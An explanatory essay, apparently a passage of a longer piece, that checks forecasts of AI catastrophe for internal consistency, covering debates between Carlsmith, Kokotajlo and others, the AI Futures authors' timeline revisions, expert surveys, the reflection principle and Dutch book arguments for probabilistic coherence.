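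Only the last two points are about what an early date would change. The first two are reasons to think the risk is low whenever the systems arrive, so they could be right even if early arrival is much more dangerous than late arrival. Carlsmith could grant that less time means more danger and still keep his 5%. For example, if he gave arrival by 2035 a 20% chance, he could put the risk at 15% for those early systems and just under 5% for later ones. The early risk would be about three times the later one but far below Kokotajlo's 50%.

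Kokotajlo also questioned the overall level of Carlsmith's estimate. He thought the reasoning behind it was so general that it would have given a low probability to a nuclear winter in the twentieth century. Someone using it could have argued that countries wouldn't build enough weapons, wouldn't risk accidents, or would pull back after the first explosion. Yet Kokotajlo put the probability of a nuclear winter at more than 10%, and he considered it much easier to avoid than an AI catastrophe because everyone can see that nuclear weapons are dangerous.

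Carlsmith replied that he wasn't relying on such a general argument. He said that nuclear weapons, unlike most AI systems, are designed to destroy, and that a large nuclear war might not put enough smoke into the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. He also thought it highly questionable that even a nuclear winter would permanently disempower or kill nearly everyone, a step that considerably lowers his AI estimate. He was sympathetic to a weaker version of the point, that the history of climate change, nuclear weapons and laboratory accidents makes it hard to be confident that people will stop deploying a dangerous technology after seeing evidence of the danger.

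Kokotajlo is probably right that earlier arrival raises the risk, since less time to prepare is rarely an advantage. A forecaster might disagree, perhaps because she thinks fewer companies could build the systems early on, but she would need an argument. The size of the effect is an open question, and the 50% premise holds only if the effect is large or the risk is high at every date. The sanity check therefore shows that Carlsmith can't share Kokotajlo's view of early arrival unless he thinks early arrival is very unlikely, but it doesn't show that he contradicts himself.

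### Buterin's 12% and 9%

On Liron Shapira's debate show, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% and a probability of at least 9% for extinction by 2050. A LessWrong reader divided the second number by the first and found that extinction by 2050 accounts for at least 75% of Buterin's p(doom), a share the reader thought was much too high.

The division is correct if the extinction is one that AI causes and so counts as doom. (If the 9% included extinction by other means, the share could be lower.) Buterin's numbers are then easy to satisfy with a single distribution:

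- extinction by 2050: 9%
- any other kind of doom, at any time: 3%
- no doom: 88%

So his probabilities are coherent, and the reader accused him only of overconfidence. The 3% has to cover a lot, including extinction after 2050, takeovers that leave people alive, and permanent dystopias. For comparison, the reader gave 60% to doom and 10% to extinction by 2050, so extinction by 2050 made up about 17% of the reader's probability of doom.

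He also cited Christiano's 2023 estimates of 20% for the death of most humans and 46% for an irreversibly damaged future. The first is 43% of the second. The reader lowered that ratio to under 30%, because the death of most humans isn't extinction, and noted that powerful AI might arrive too late to cause extinction by 2050. These adjustments are reasonable, but they show only that Buterin disagrees with Christiano.

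A timeline makes the objection more precise. Suppose Buterin gave powerful AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2050. If it did arrive by then, the risk of extinction by 2050 would be 9/60, or 15%. At most 3 points of his probability of doom would be left for the other 40% of futures, so the risk of doom in them could be at most 7.5%. It could be that high only if AI arriving by 2050 never caused any other kind of doom. He could defend the gap between 15% and 7.5% with Kokotajlo's reasons for fearing early arrival. It is harder to justify such a low probability for a takeover that leaves people alive, unless by "doom" he mostly means extinction.

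The reader suspected that Buterin would respond by raising his p(doom) and keeping his estimate for 2050. That would make sense if he had overlooked the slower and less deadly kinds of doom. But he could also lower the estimate for 2050 or defend both numbers, and the ratio gives no reason to prefer any of these responses.

### The AI Futures authors' changing timelines

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* come from forecasters who have revised their timeline several times. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 when *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026, Lifland and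 Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Then their timelines shortened again. Three milestones appear in the revisions:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
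- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

| Update in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount |
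| August | The authors' timelines became slightly shorter; Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November | All the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave 35–65% to top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress on coding tasks. It estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

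The biggest reason for the November change was a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret the report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Lifland said his median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

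An author's forecasts for different AI milestones can be checked against each other. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best humans at everything, including AI research, so an author who gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 must give a superhuman AI researcher at least a 65% chance by then too. Likewise, if an automated coder comes first, its median arrival date can't be later than the researcher's. Kokotajlo's medians were consistent with this order. In April his median for the coder was mid-2028, and in August his median for the researcher was the end of 2028.

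It is harder to tell whether the authors' risk estimates moved with their timelines. The summary of the November update gives dates but no new probability of catastrophe. Kokotajlo's 70% and Lifland's estimates for the separate plans both come from July, when both men still expected later dates.

The timeline average shows how far the 70% might have to move. In August, Kokotajlo thought a superhuman AI researcher equally likely to arrive before 2029 or later. If his headline was 70% at that point, the risks for early and late arrival had to average 70%. If early arrival meant certain catastrophe, the risk for late arrival would be 40%, which is as far apart as they can be if early arrival is the more dangerous. Now suppose he raises the chance of arrival before 2029 to 80%. Then

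- with risks of 70% and 70%, the headline stays at 70%;
- with risks of 85% and 55%, it rises to 0.80 × 85% + 0.20 × 55%, or 79%;
- with risks of 100% and 40%, it rises to 0.80 × 100% + 0.20 × 40%, or 88%.

So a large change in his timeline might not change his headline number, and it couldn't raise that number by more than 18 points unless he also changed his estimate of the risk at some date. The 80% is a guess, but the pattern holds for anyone whose headline number is already high.

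The November figures also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so using them as weights can overstate the chance of early arrival. Suppose Kokotajlo gives early arrival 80% on that assumption but thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays the AI beyond 2028. His overall probability of early arrival is then 0.75 × 80%, or 60%, and the largest possible headline number in the example drops from 88% to 76%. Deliberate slowdowns would also make up more of the late-arrival cases, and he considers them much safer, so the true figure might be lower still.

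The new dates cause a different problem for Lifland's plans. In July, for example, he gave a 28% chance of takeover under Plan A if somebody attempts it from early 2029. With a median of about 2030 for a superhuman AI researcher, starting then would probably have been early enough. If such an AI arrives in 2027, the same plan would start more than a year too late. His 28% may still be right for futures in which AI progress is slower than he now expects, but it no longer applies to the choice he thinks governments face.

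Kokotajlo and Lifland sound more worried. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry", and Lifland fears that humanity might lose control within 3–12 months. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that China could probably steal the training recipe if a company built one soon. These are reasons to think early arrival is especially dangerous, much like the ones Kokotajlo gave Carlsmith. But they could be more alarmed without having a higher p(doom), because a shorter timeline raises the probability of a catastrophe within a year even if the overall estimate stays the same.

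Mowshowitz also links speed to danger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that if AI starts rapidly improving itself as soon as METR's findings suggest, it would probably kill everyone. But he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he can hold that view and still give a lower headline probability of catastrophe than someone who expects such a researcher that year.

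Others reject the new timeline. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter real-world tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. Neither point shows that the authors' numbers are inconsistent. A reader who finds Naam more convincing could keep the authors' risk for each arrival date but weight those risks by a later timeline, which would lower the headline number.

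### Surveys that ask about both timelines and risk

If AGI is more dangerous when it arrives early, people with shorter timelines might be expected to give higher probabilities of catastrophe. A February 2026 survey found a weak tendency of this kind among 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. They also estimated the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and the median answer was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones.

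The correlation between the AGI year and the risk was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. But differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (the square of 0.25). With 59 people, a correlation at least this strong would appear about one time in eighteen if the two were unrelated.

A correlation across people also differs from the timeline average, which relates one person's probabilities to each other. Respondents with short timelines may give higher risks because they think early arrival is dangerous. Or they may tend to find dramatic claims about AI plausible, in which case persuading one of them that AGI is further away might not change her p(doom). To find out, the organizers would have had to ask each person for the risk at several arrival dates.

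The survey is also a weak test of the date ceiling. The highest answer to the risk question was 95%. If AI causes nearly all of that risk, the respondent must be about 95% sure that sufficiently powerful AI will arrive before 2100. But the organizers asked only for the years by which AGI would be 25% and 50% likely. Nobody's 50% year was later than 2045, so everyone's ceiling is at least 50% by then, but the answers don't show whether it reaches 95% by 2100. The risk question also wasn't limited to AI, so some of the 95% could come from nuclear war or other causes.

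The median AGI forecast was around 2033 and the median risk estimate was 25%, but these don't necessarily describe one typical respondent, because someone in the middle on timelines may be near the top on risk. The group was also unusual, since people who doubt that AI is dangerous, or think it is a long way off, seldom become leaders in AI safety.

The AI Impacts surveys reached a much broader group. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The median risk of extinction or disempowerment from AI was 5% in both surveys.

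A group's timelines can change while its headline number stays the same, even if no individual forecaster is being inconsistent. The two surveys drew on different respondents, and the median can stay at a popular round number while many individual answers rise. A researcher who expects the same danger whenever advanced AI arrives also has no reason to change her estimate. Only answers from people who took both surveys, along with their risk estimates for different arrival dates, could show whether anyone had failed to update.

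Disagreement about timelines doesn't explain most of the disagreement about risk. According to Sarma and colleagues, even coworkers who share a background and have the same evidence can disagree widely about both. METR's pilot study *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters to suppose that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts thought this would make a threefold acceleration of AI progress more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more skeptical. The two groups also disagreed strongly about the likelihood of all four extreme societal events in the study. Even if they agreed on when AI will be able to replace researchers, they would still disagree about what happens next.

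## Consistency with the forecaster's own expected changes of mind

A forecaster who expects to see powerful AI arrive by 2030 can ask how likely she will think catastrophe is when it does. Her answer must also be consistent with her current probability of catastrophe.

Suppose the example forecaster has made her numbers consistent by raising her headline probability to 31% and keeping the other three. Next year she will find out whether governments have agreed to slow down, and she expects to learn nothing else that matters. Her credence will fall to 10% if they have, which she thinks is 30% likely, and rise to 40% if they haven't. Her expected future credence is therefore 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 40% = 31%, the same as her credence now.

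The two always match for a coherent forecaster who expects to update properly. Let E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ be the things she might learn, exactly one of which is true. Updating properly, or conditionalizing, means that when she learns Eᵢ and nothing more, her new credence in catastrophe is the conditional probability she already had, P(D|Eᵢ). The average of her possible future credences is therefore

P(E₁) × P(D|E₁) + P(E₂) × P(D|E₂) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(D|Eₙ),

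which equals P(D) by the law of total probability.

This determines the average of her future credences but not which way she will probably move. Although she is 70% confident that she will be more worried next year, she shouldn't move to 40% now, because the 30% chance of falling 21 points balances the 70% chance of rising 9.

### How likely a large change of mind can be

The same reasoning limits how likely she can think it that she will ever become much more worried. Let p be her credence now, and let R be the claim that it will one day reach some higher level c. When it first gets there, her evidence will make catastrophe at least c likely. So by her own lights, at least a share c of the futures in which R is true end in catastrophe, and

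p = P(D) ≥ P(D and R) ≥ P(R) × c.

Dividing by c gives P(R) ≤ p/c. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% should therefore give at most a 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%, chance to ever reaching 50%. Of 1,000 futures that she considers equally likely, 50 end in catastrophe. If she reached 50% in 200 of them, at least 100 of those would have to end in catastrophe, twice as many as her 5% allows.

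For falls, the rule applies to the chance of survival, so the probability of ever dropping to a lower level c is at most (1 − p)/(1 − c). A person who is 99.99% sure of doom can give at most a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%. But a person at 5% can be up to 96% confident of someday dropping to 1%. Someone with a low estimate can therefore be confident that it will fall further, but not that it will rise sharply.

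### Carlsmith on predictable fear

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people who aren't worried about AI until a company releases a better model, then become much more worried. Their reaction makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but if they had expected it, they should have been worried already.

His example uses GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. A forecaster is 80% confident that it will be "scary smart". She would put doom at 50% if she saw such a system and at 10% otherwise, so her headline probability should be 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10%, or 42%. But today the system is still abstract to her, and she guesses that seeing it would put her at 20% instead of 50%, which gives her a headline of 18%. She has mispredicted the credence she would have if the system came out. Comparing her headline with her scenarios wouldn't expose this mistake, because 18%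 is the correct average of the numbers she states.

Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because they can accept something intellectually without it feeling real to them, like soldiers who know that war is terrible and are still unprepared for the trenches. He noticed himself making it when researchers put 25 AI agents into a small simulated town. The experiment made him more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have said such an experiment was very likely.

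He also found the mistake in his own 2021 report. His 5% for catastrophe by 2070 and his 65% for the arrival of the relevant systems implied a risk of about 8% once they existed. He realized that he would be more frightened than that if he were looking at machines that outperform people in science, strategy and persuasion. If he had expected to put the risk at 30% once the systems arrived, for instance, that scenario alone would have contributed 0.65 × 30%, or almost 20 points, to his overall estimate, which was only 5%. Readers couldn't have learned this reason for his later revision from the new total alone.

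The conflict is sharper for people who dismiss the risk. Suppose a forecaster at 1% thinks there is an even chance that she will see AI that would raise her probability to 10%. That possibility alone implies a current probability of at least 5%, five times the one she states. Or suppose another forecaster says she will stay below one in a thousand until the argument appears in a journal like *Nature*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper appearing, and it would take her above 1%, she should already be above one in a thousand.

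Carlsmith applies the limit to a figure from the philosopher David Thorstad, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who holds it can give at most one chance in 50,000 to ever reaching 1%. She therefore can't think that an impressive GPT-6 is more likely than not and also expect to be at 1% when she sees it. (Thorstad later called the figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense.)

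All of this assumes that the later fear would be reasonable. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate today. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the later fear is a judgment call. He generally trusts his future self on AI, because that self will have seen much more, and he would defer to it whether it was calmer or more frightened. A skeptic can disagree and keep her 1%, but then she has to say now that her later fear would be a mistake.

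### When worry can be expected to rise

Carlsmith thinks that people should usually expect evidence to move them toward what they already believe. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% probability believes it probably won't happen, so she should usually expect to become less worried as evidence arrives. He wishes he had asked himself in 2021 whether he really expected to become less worried.

There are exceptions, and Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, suggested one to him. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after the first mile will tell you so. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your credence in dying is therefore 8%, and you are 80% confident that it will rise to 10% after a mile. That confidence equals the limit p/c, since 8% divided by 10% is 80%.

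Even here, evidence improves your credences on average. Of 100 such trips, 92 end safely. After the first mile, your credence rises to 10% in 72 of those and falls to zero in the other 20. The average across the 92 safe trips is 7.8%, slightly less than the 8% you started with.

A person who thinks that AGI will probably arrive and carries a small risk may be in the same position. Her worry rises as the years pass without an "AI winter", a long stall in progress, and falls later if the systems turn out to be safe. For this to work, she must expect little early evidence about how dangerous AGI will be, just as the boater can't hear from a mile away how big the waterfall is. The expected rise must also be modest. If catastrophe requires AGI and her probability of AGI is *a*, learning only that AGI will arrive multiplies her probability of catastrophe by 1/*a*. If *a* is 80%, for example, an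 8% probability of catastrophe rises to 10%. If it rises to 50% instead, either she has learned something surprising about the danger or one of her estimates was wrong.

### The reflection principle and Dutch books over time

Philosophers have used bets to try to show that a person who ignores these constraints is irrational. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable given the bettor's own credences, that together lose money whatever happens. The bets are usually all made at one time. Lewis extended the idea to bets made at different times in *Why conditionalize?* (1999), which he wrote as a course handout in 1972. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973, with credit to Lewis.

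Carlsmith's forecaster can serve as the victim. She is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be scary smart, and her credence in doom on that supposition is 20%, but a bookie knows that she will go to 50% if it happens. He offers her three bets about a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting on such a ticket.)

1. Now, she sells him the ticket for $20. The sale is off unless GPT-6 is scary smart.
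2. Now, she bets that GPT-6 will be scary smart. She wins $6 if it is and loses $24 if it isn't, which is fair at 80%.
3. Later, if GPT-6 is scary smart, she buys the ticket back for $50.

| | Sale of the ticket | Bet on GPT-6 | Buying the ticket back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 is scary smart | +$20 | +$6 | −$50 | −$24 |
| GPT-6 isn't scary smart | 0 | −$24 | 0 | −$24 |

She loses $24 either way, and doom doesn't change the loss because she ends up with her own ticket. The loss is the ticket's payout times the chance of the evidence times the gap between the two credences, or $100 × 0.80 × 0.30. It disappears only if she conditionalizes, which makes the gap zero.

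In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used the same kind of book to argue for a broader requirement, the reflection principle:

P(D | my later credence in D is r) = r.

A forecaster who obeys the reflection principle assigns catastrophe a 50% probability on the supposition that she will assign it 50% next year. Her current probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She treats her later self as an expert, regardless of whether that self has learned more, forgotten things or been drinking.

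In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2023) argues that van Fraassen's Dutch book doesn't guarantee a loss, because its last bet depends on the bettor's later credence and the bookie could be wrong about that. If her credence is 50% and he thinks it isn't, he doesn't sell the ticket back, and she gains $26 if there is no doom. Rescorla thinks the Dutch book against people who don't conditionalize survives this objection, though he leaves open whether it proves they are irrational. In *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) replied that Rescorla relies on a weakened concept of sure loss.

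### Objections to deferring to a later self

The more serious objections are cases where following the reflection principle would be foolish. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects several, including William Talbott's example about memory loss. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Your later credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will be 10%. To follow the principle, you would have to adopt that credence now, even though you can see that you are eating spaghetti.

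The same problem arises when people expect to become irrational. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) imagines someone who may become sure, after ten drinks, that she can drive safely. The principle implies that she should be sure now that, if she did become sure of this, she would be right.

David Christensen concluded in 1991 that a person's credences at different times don't have to be consistent with each other. If one person puts doom at 20% and another puts it at 50%, a bookie can buy a ticket from the first for $20 and sell it to the second for $50, so together they are certain to lose $30. Nobody would call either of them irrational for that. On his view, disagreeing with your later self may be no more irrational than disagreeing with someone else.

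Briggs objects that people couldn't reason or plan if their earlier and later selves agreed no more than strangers do. Briggs restricts the principle to someone who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Others should correct for the error they expect. If Carlsmith's forecaster thinks that 20 points of her future 50% would come from panic, she should count it as 30%, and her headline probability should be 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 10%, or 26%. That is well below 42% but still above the 18% she gave.

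Briggs also distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. A person who fails to conditionalize is incoherent over time, while a person who violates the reflection principle only suspects that she will be, and her suspicion may be justified. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* argues that Briggs's formal test for telling the two apart makes the standard for coherence too strict. But the forecaster who expects to panic doesn't need a formal test, because she can say which part of her future fear she distrusts.

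Christensen's comparison is convincing for changes of mind that nobody foresaw. It is a weak defense for a forecaster who says today that her probability of catastrophe is 18%, that it will probably be 50% when she sees GPT-6, and that 50% will then be the right response to the evidence. She holds all three opinions now, so the conflict is among her present credences rather than between her present and future selves.

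### What a record of changing estimates shows

A forecaster's past estimates are weaker evidence of incoherence, because coherent people change their minds whenever they learn something. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled after 2021. By the rule p/c, he should have given that at most a 50% chance, and an event with a 50% chance is not surprising. The blogger who went from 3.38% to 17.42% in a year should have given such a rise at most a 19% chance. But most of his increase came from dropping a method he decided was wrong, and the rule covers only changes that come from learning about the world, not from finding a mistake in one's own reasoning.

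If 100 people each put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, each can consistently assign up to a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 50%. They all read the same news, so if one of them reaches 50%, many others probably will too. A rise across the whole field may therefore reflect a single surprising development, which makes it weaker evidence of inconsistency than 100 independent rises would be.

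Repeated swings are harder to excuse. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* pointed out that someone whose probability goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times should have thought beforehand that this had less than a 0.5% chance of happening. Each rise has a probability of at most 20/30 and each fall at most 70/80, and ten of each multiply to about 0.46%. Christiano's daily swings between 33% and 66% are wider still. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their number depends on which considerations they happen to be thinking about. If so, the swings are errors in assessing their own opinion and are little guide to how they respond to new evidence.

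A forecaster should worry if her forecasts have been drifting in one direction and she expects the drift to continue. The AI Futures forecasters don't fit this pattern, since they moved their timelines later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. But if a forecaster has raised her p(doom) after each of the last five major models, expects on average to raise it again after the sixth, and thinks she will be right to, she should raise it now. If she only thinks another rise is likely, and also sees some chance of a large fall, she may be in the boater's position and have nothing to correct.

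Carlsmith warns against using any of this to keep an estimate low. A former skeptic who now finds 20% reasonable might hesitate to adopt it, because her old estimate implied that such a large increase was almost impossible. But her old estimate may have been far too low, in which case he recommends saying "oops" and moving to 20%.

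## What the Dutch-book argument proves and what it does not

The bookie in the previous section had to wait for the forecaster to see GPT-6 and change her mind. If someone's credences conflict today, he can place all his bets at once and be sure of a profit. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, mentioned this almost in passing in a 1926 essay, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. It is now the most famous argument that credences should obey the rules of probability.

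The person from the first section gives a claim 75% and its negation 30%. She would pay 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. She would then have spent $1.05 on two tickets that together return exactly $1.

The argument has four premises:

1. Credences fix fair prices. If your credence in a claim is 15%, you regard 15 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and you would buy or sell at that price.
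2. Bets that are fair one at a time remain acceptable together.
3. If your prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices loses money however things turn out.
4. Anyone open to such a loss has a rational defect.

The third premise is a mathematical theorem, and the dispute is about the other three. Authors often leave the second premise unstated, but Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument needs it whenever a book contains more than one bet.

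### The book against the example forecaster

The example forecaster gives a 30% probability to a slowdown, 10% to catastrophe if there is a slowdown, 40% to catastrophe if there isn't, and 15% to catastrophe overall. De Finetti turned conditional probabilities into prices by using a bet with a refund. A ticket on catastrophe given a slowdown pays $1 if both happen, pays nothing if there is a slowdown but no catastrophe, and is refunded if there is no slowdown. The fair price of this ticket is 10 cents, because her conditional probability is 10%.

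Suppose for now that someone can settle every bet, even after a catastrophe. The bookie proposes four trades, all at her own prices:

1. She sells him a $1 ticket on catastrophe for $0.15.
2. She buys a $1 ticket on catastrophe given a slowdown for $0.10.
3. She buys a $1 ticket on catastrophe given no slowdown for $0.40.
4. She sells him a ticket that pays $0.30 if there is a slowdown, for $0.09 (30% of $0.30).

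| What happens | Trade 1 | Trade 2 | Trade 3 | Trade 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, catastrophe | −$0.85 | +$0.90 | 0 | −$0.21 | −$0.16 |
| Slowdown, no catastrophe | +$0.15 | −$0.10 | 0 | −$0.21 | −$0.16 |
| No slowdown, catastrophe | −$0.85 | 0 | +$0.60 | +$0.09 | −$0.16 |
| No slowdown, no catastrophe | +$0.15 | 0 | −$0.40 | +$0.09 | −$0.16 |

She loses 16 cents in every case, which is exactly the gap between the 31% that her other numbers imply and the 15% she states. The second and third trades together give her a ticket on catastrophe that costs 10 cents if there is a slowdown and 40 cents if there isn't. The fourth trade evens out the cost. It takes 21 cents from her after a slowdown and gives her 9 cents otherwise, so she pays 31 cents either way. She has bought for 31 cents the same ticket that she sold for 15. (The fourth ticket pays 30 cents because that is the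 difference between 40 and 10. It is a coincidence that she also gives a slowdown 30%.)

The same method works for any four numbers of this kind. The loss per dollar is the difference between the implied and stated headline probabilities. If the stated one is higher, the bookie reverses every trade. He doesn't need to know anything about AI. Hájek remarks that the bookie could be "a bumbling idiot" who offers the right bets by accident. The forecaster could find the loss herself with arithmetic alone, so it differs from losing money to someone who knows more than she does.

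### Whether credences fix prices

People have many reasons to pay more or less for a ticket than their credence suggests. In one of Hájek's examples, someone who needs $1 for the bus home will gamble at poor odds for a chance of getting it. Timing also matters, because the seller gets the money at once and the buyer has to wait. If a ticket on catastrophe pays out in 2050 and the forecaster could earn 3% a year above inflation elsewhere, a dollar paid then is worth about 49 cents to her now. She would happily sell a ticket for 15 cents but pay only about 7 cents for one.

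Defenders of the argument can measure the prizes in utility, meaning whatever the person ultimately values, instead of money. But the usual definition of utility comes from another theorem, also due to Ramsey. It shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if she had coherent credences and were maximizing expected utility. A philosopher who accepts those conditions as requirements of rationality already has an argument for coherence and doesn't need the Dutch-book argument.

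Hedden (2013), in *Incoherence without exploitability*, objects to the first premise even for people who value each additional dollar equally. He thinks a person should judge a bet by its expected utility. To calculate it, she multiplies her gain or loss in each outcome by her credence in that outcome, then adds the results. This method agrees with the first premise if her credences are coherent, but may not otherwise.

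Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, illustrates the problem with a man who is 60% confident that it will rain and 20% confident that it won't. By the first premise, a £100 ticket on rain is worth £60 to him, so he should be glad to sell one for £65. But the expected utility of selling it is

0.60 × (−£35) + 0.20 × £65 = −£8,

so on Hedden's view he should refuse, and the bookie can't complete the book. Wroński and Godziszewski, in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, extended the idea by specifying a whole class of incoherent people who, they argue, are immune to the classic argument. The first premise works smoothly only for people whose credences in a claim and its negation add up to 100%, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

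Hedden's objection doesn't help the example forecaster. If she gives 85% to no catastrophe, the expected utility of her first trade is 0.15 × (−$0.85) + 0.85 × $0.15, which is zero. The other three trades also have an expected utility of zero, so she has no reason to refuse any of the four.

But she could calculate the first trade differently. Her probabilities for a slowdown, and for catastrophe with and without one, give 3%, 27%, 28% and 42% to the four rows of the table. Catastrophe happens in the first and third rows, with a total of 31%, so selling the ticket has an expected utility of

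0.31 × (−$0.85) + 0.69 × $0.15 = −$0.16.

So the same method gives zero if she divides the future into two outcomes and a loss of 16 cents if she divides it into four. If the bookie raised his offer to 20 cents, she should accept by the first calculation and refuse by the second.

Pettigrew describes a similar conflict, using an example about rain and wind. He suggests that an incoherent person may follow either of the two calculations, or the first premise, and that credences are irrational if they merely permit choices that are sure to lose. He reports that Hedden concludes credences are irrational if they lead to two incompatible instructions. Both views imply that the forecaster's credences are irrational, and Hedden's does so without assuming a bookie.

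### Whether fair bets remain fair together

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected to the second premise, that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple counterexample. A man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets but sensibly refuse to make both, because losing both would leave him without the bus fare.

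One bet can also affect the outcome of another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. If she hates his betting on politics, betting on Labour makes him more likely to lose a bet on her mood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz therefore restricts the argument to "stable" credences, which don't change when the person buys or sells bets on the claims.

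Such cases limit how general the argument can be. A person's only incoherent credences might be about claims where bets interfere with each other, and then a bookie has no straightforward way to exploit the incoherence.

The example forecaster doesn't have this excuse. The most she can lose on any ticket is 85 cents, and her bets won't influence whether governments slow down AI. She could still accept three trades and refuse the fourth when she sees where it leads. After the first three trades she is 5 cents ahead if there is a slowdown and 25 cents behind if there isn't, whether or not a catastrophe follows. By her own 30% for a slowdown, that position is worth

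0.30 × $0.05 − 0.70 × $0.25 = −$0.16.

The fourth trade only makes the loss certain. She values each of the first three trades at zero but the three together at minus 16 cents, and being short of bus money doesn't explain the difference.

Pruss (2019) explains this by distinguishing two ways of valuing a wager. One is to multiply each payoff by the credence in the event that triggers it and add up the results. The other is to work out what the whole wager pays in each possible case, then take an average. The two methods always agree if a person's credences obey the addition rule. The forecaster's four trades are worth nothing by the first method and minus 16 cents by the second.

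Schick's kind of objection is more serious when a book contains infinitely many bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and that Eve will have to leave the Garden only if she takes infinitely many of them. Each extra piece makes her better off, whatever else she takes, but taking them all is a disaster. Infinite books matter for rules about infinite lists of possibilities, and no check on a p(doom) needs those rules.

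### Refusing the bets, or taking the other side

A forecaster who never bets can't lose money to a bookie. Hájek compares the threat of such a loss to the risk of dying painfully in Venice. You face that risk only if you go there, but that alone is no reason to stay away. Some philosophers have replied by imagining that the forecaster must publish prices and accept every bet at them. She would then be wise to publish coherent prices, but she could do so while privately keeping her incoherent credences.

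Sure gains are another problem for the fourth premise. If the forecaster regards her prices as fair, she should also accept the four trades in reverse, buying what she sold and selling what she bought. She then gains 16 cents in every case. Hájek calls such a set of trades a Czech book. If a possible sure loss is a reason to be coherent, a possible sure gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent.

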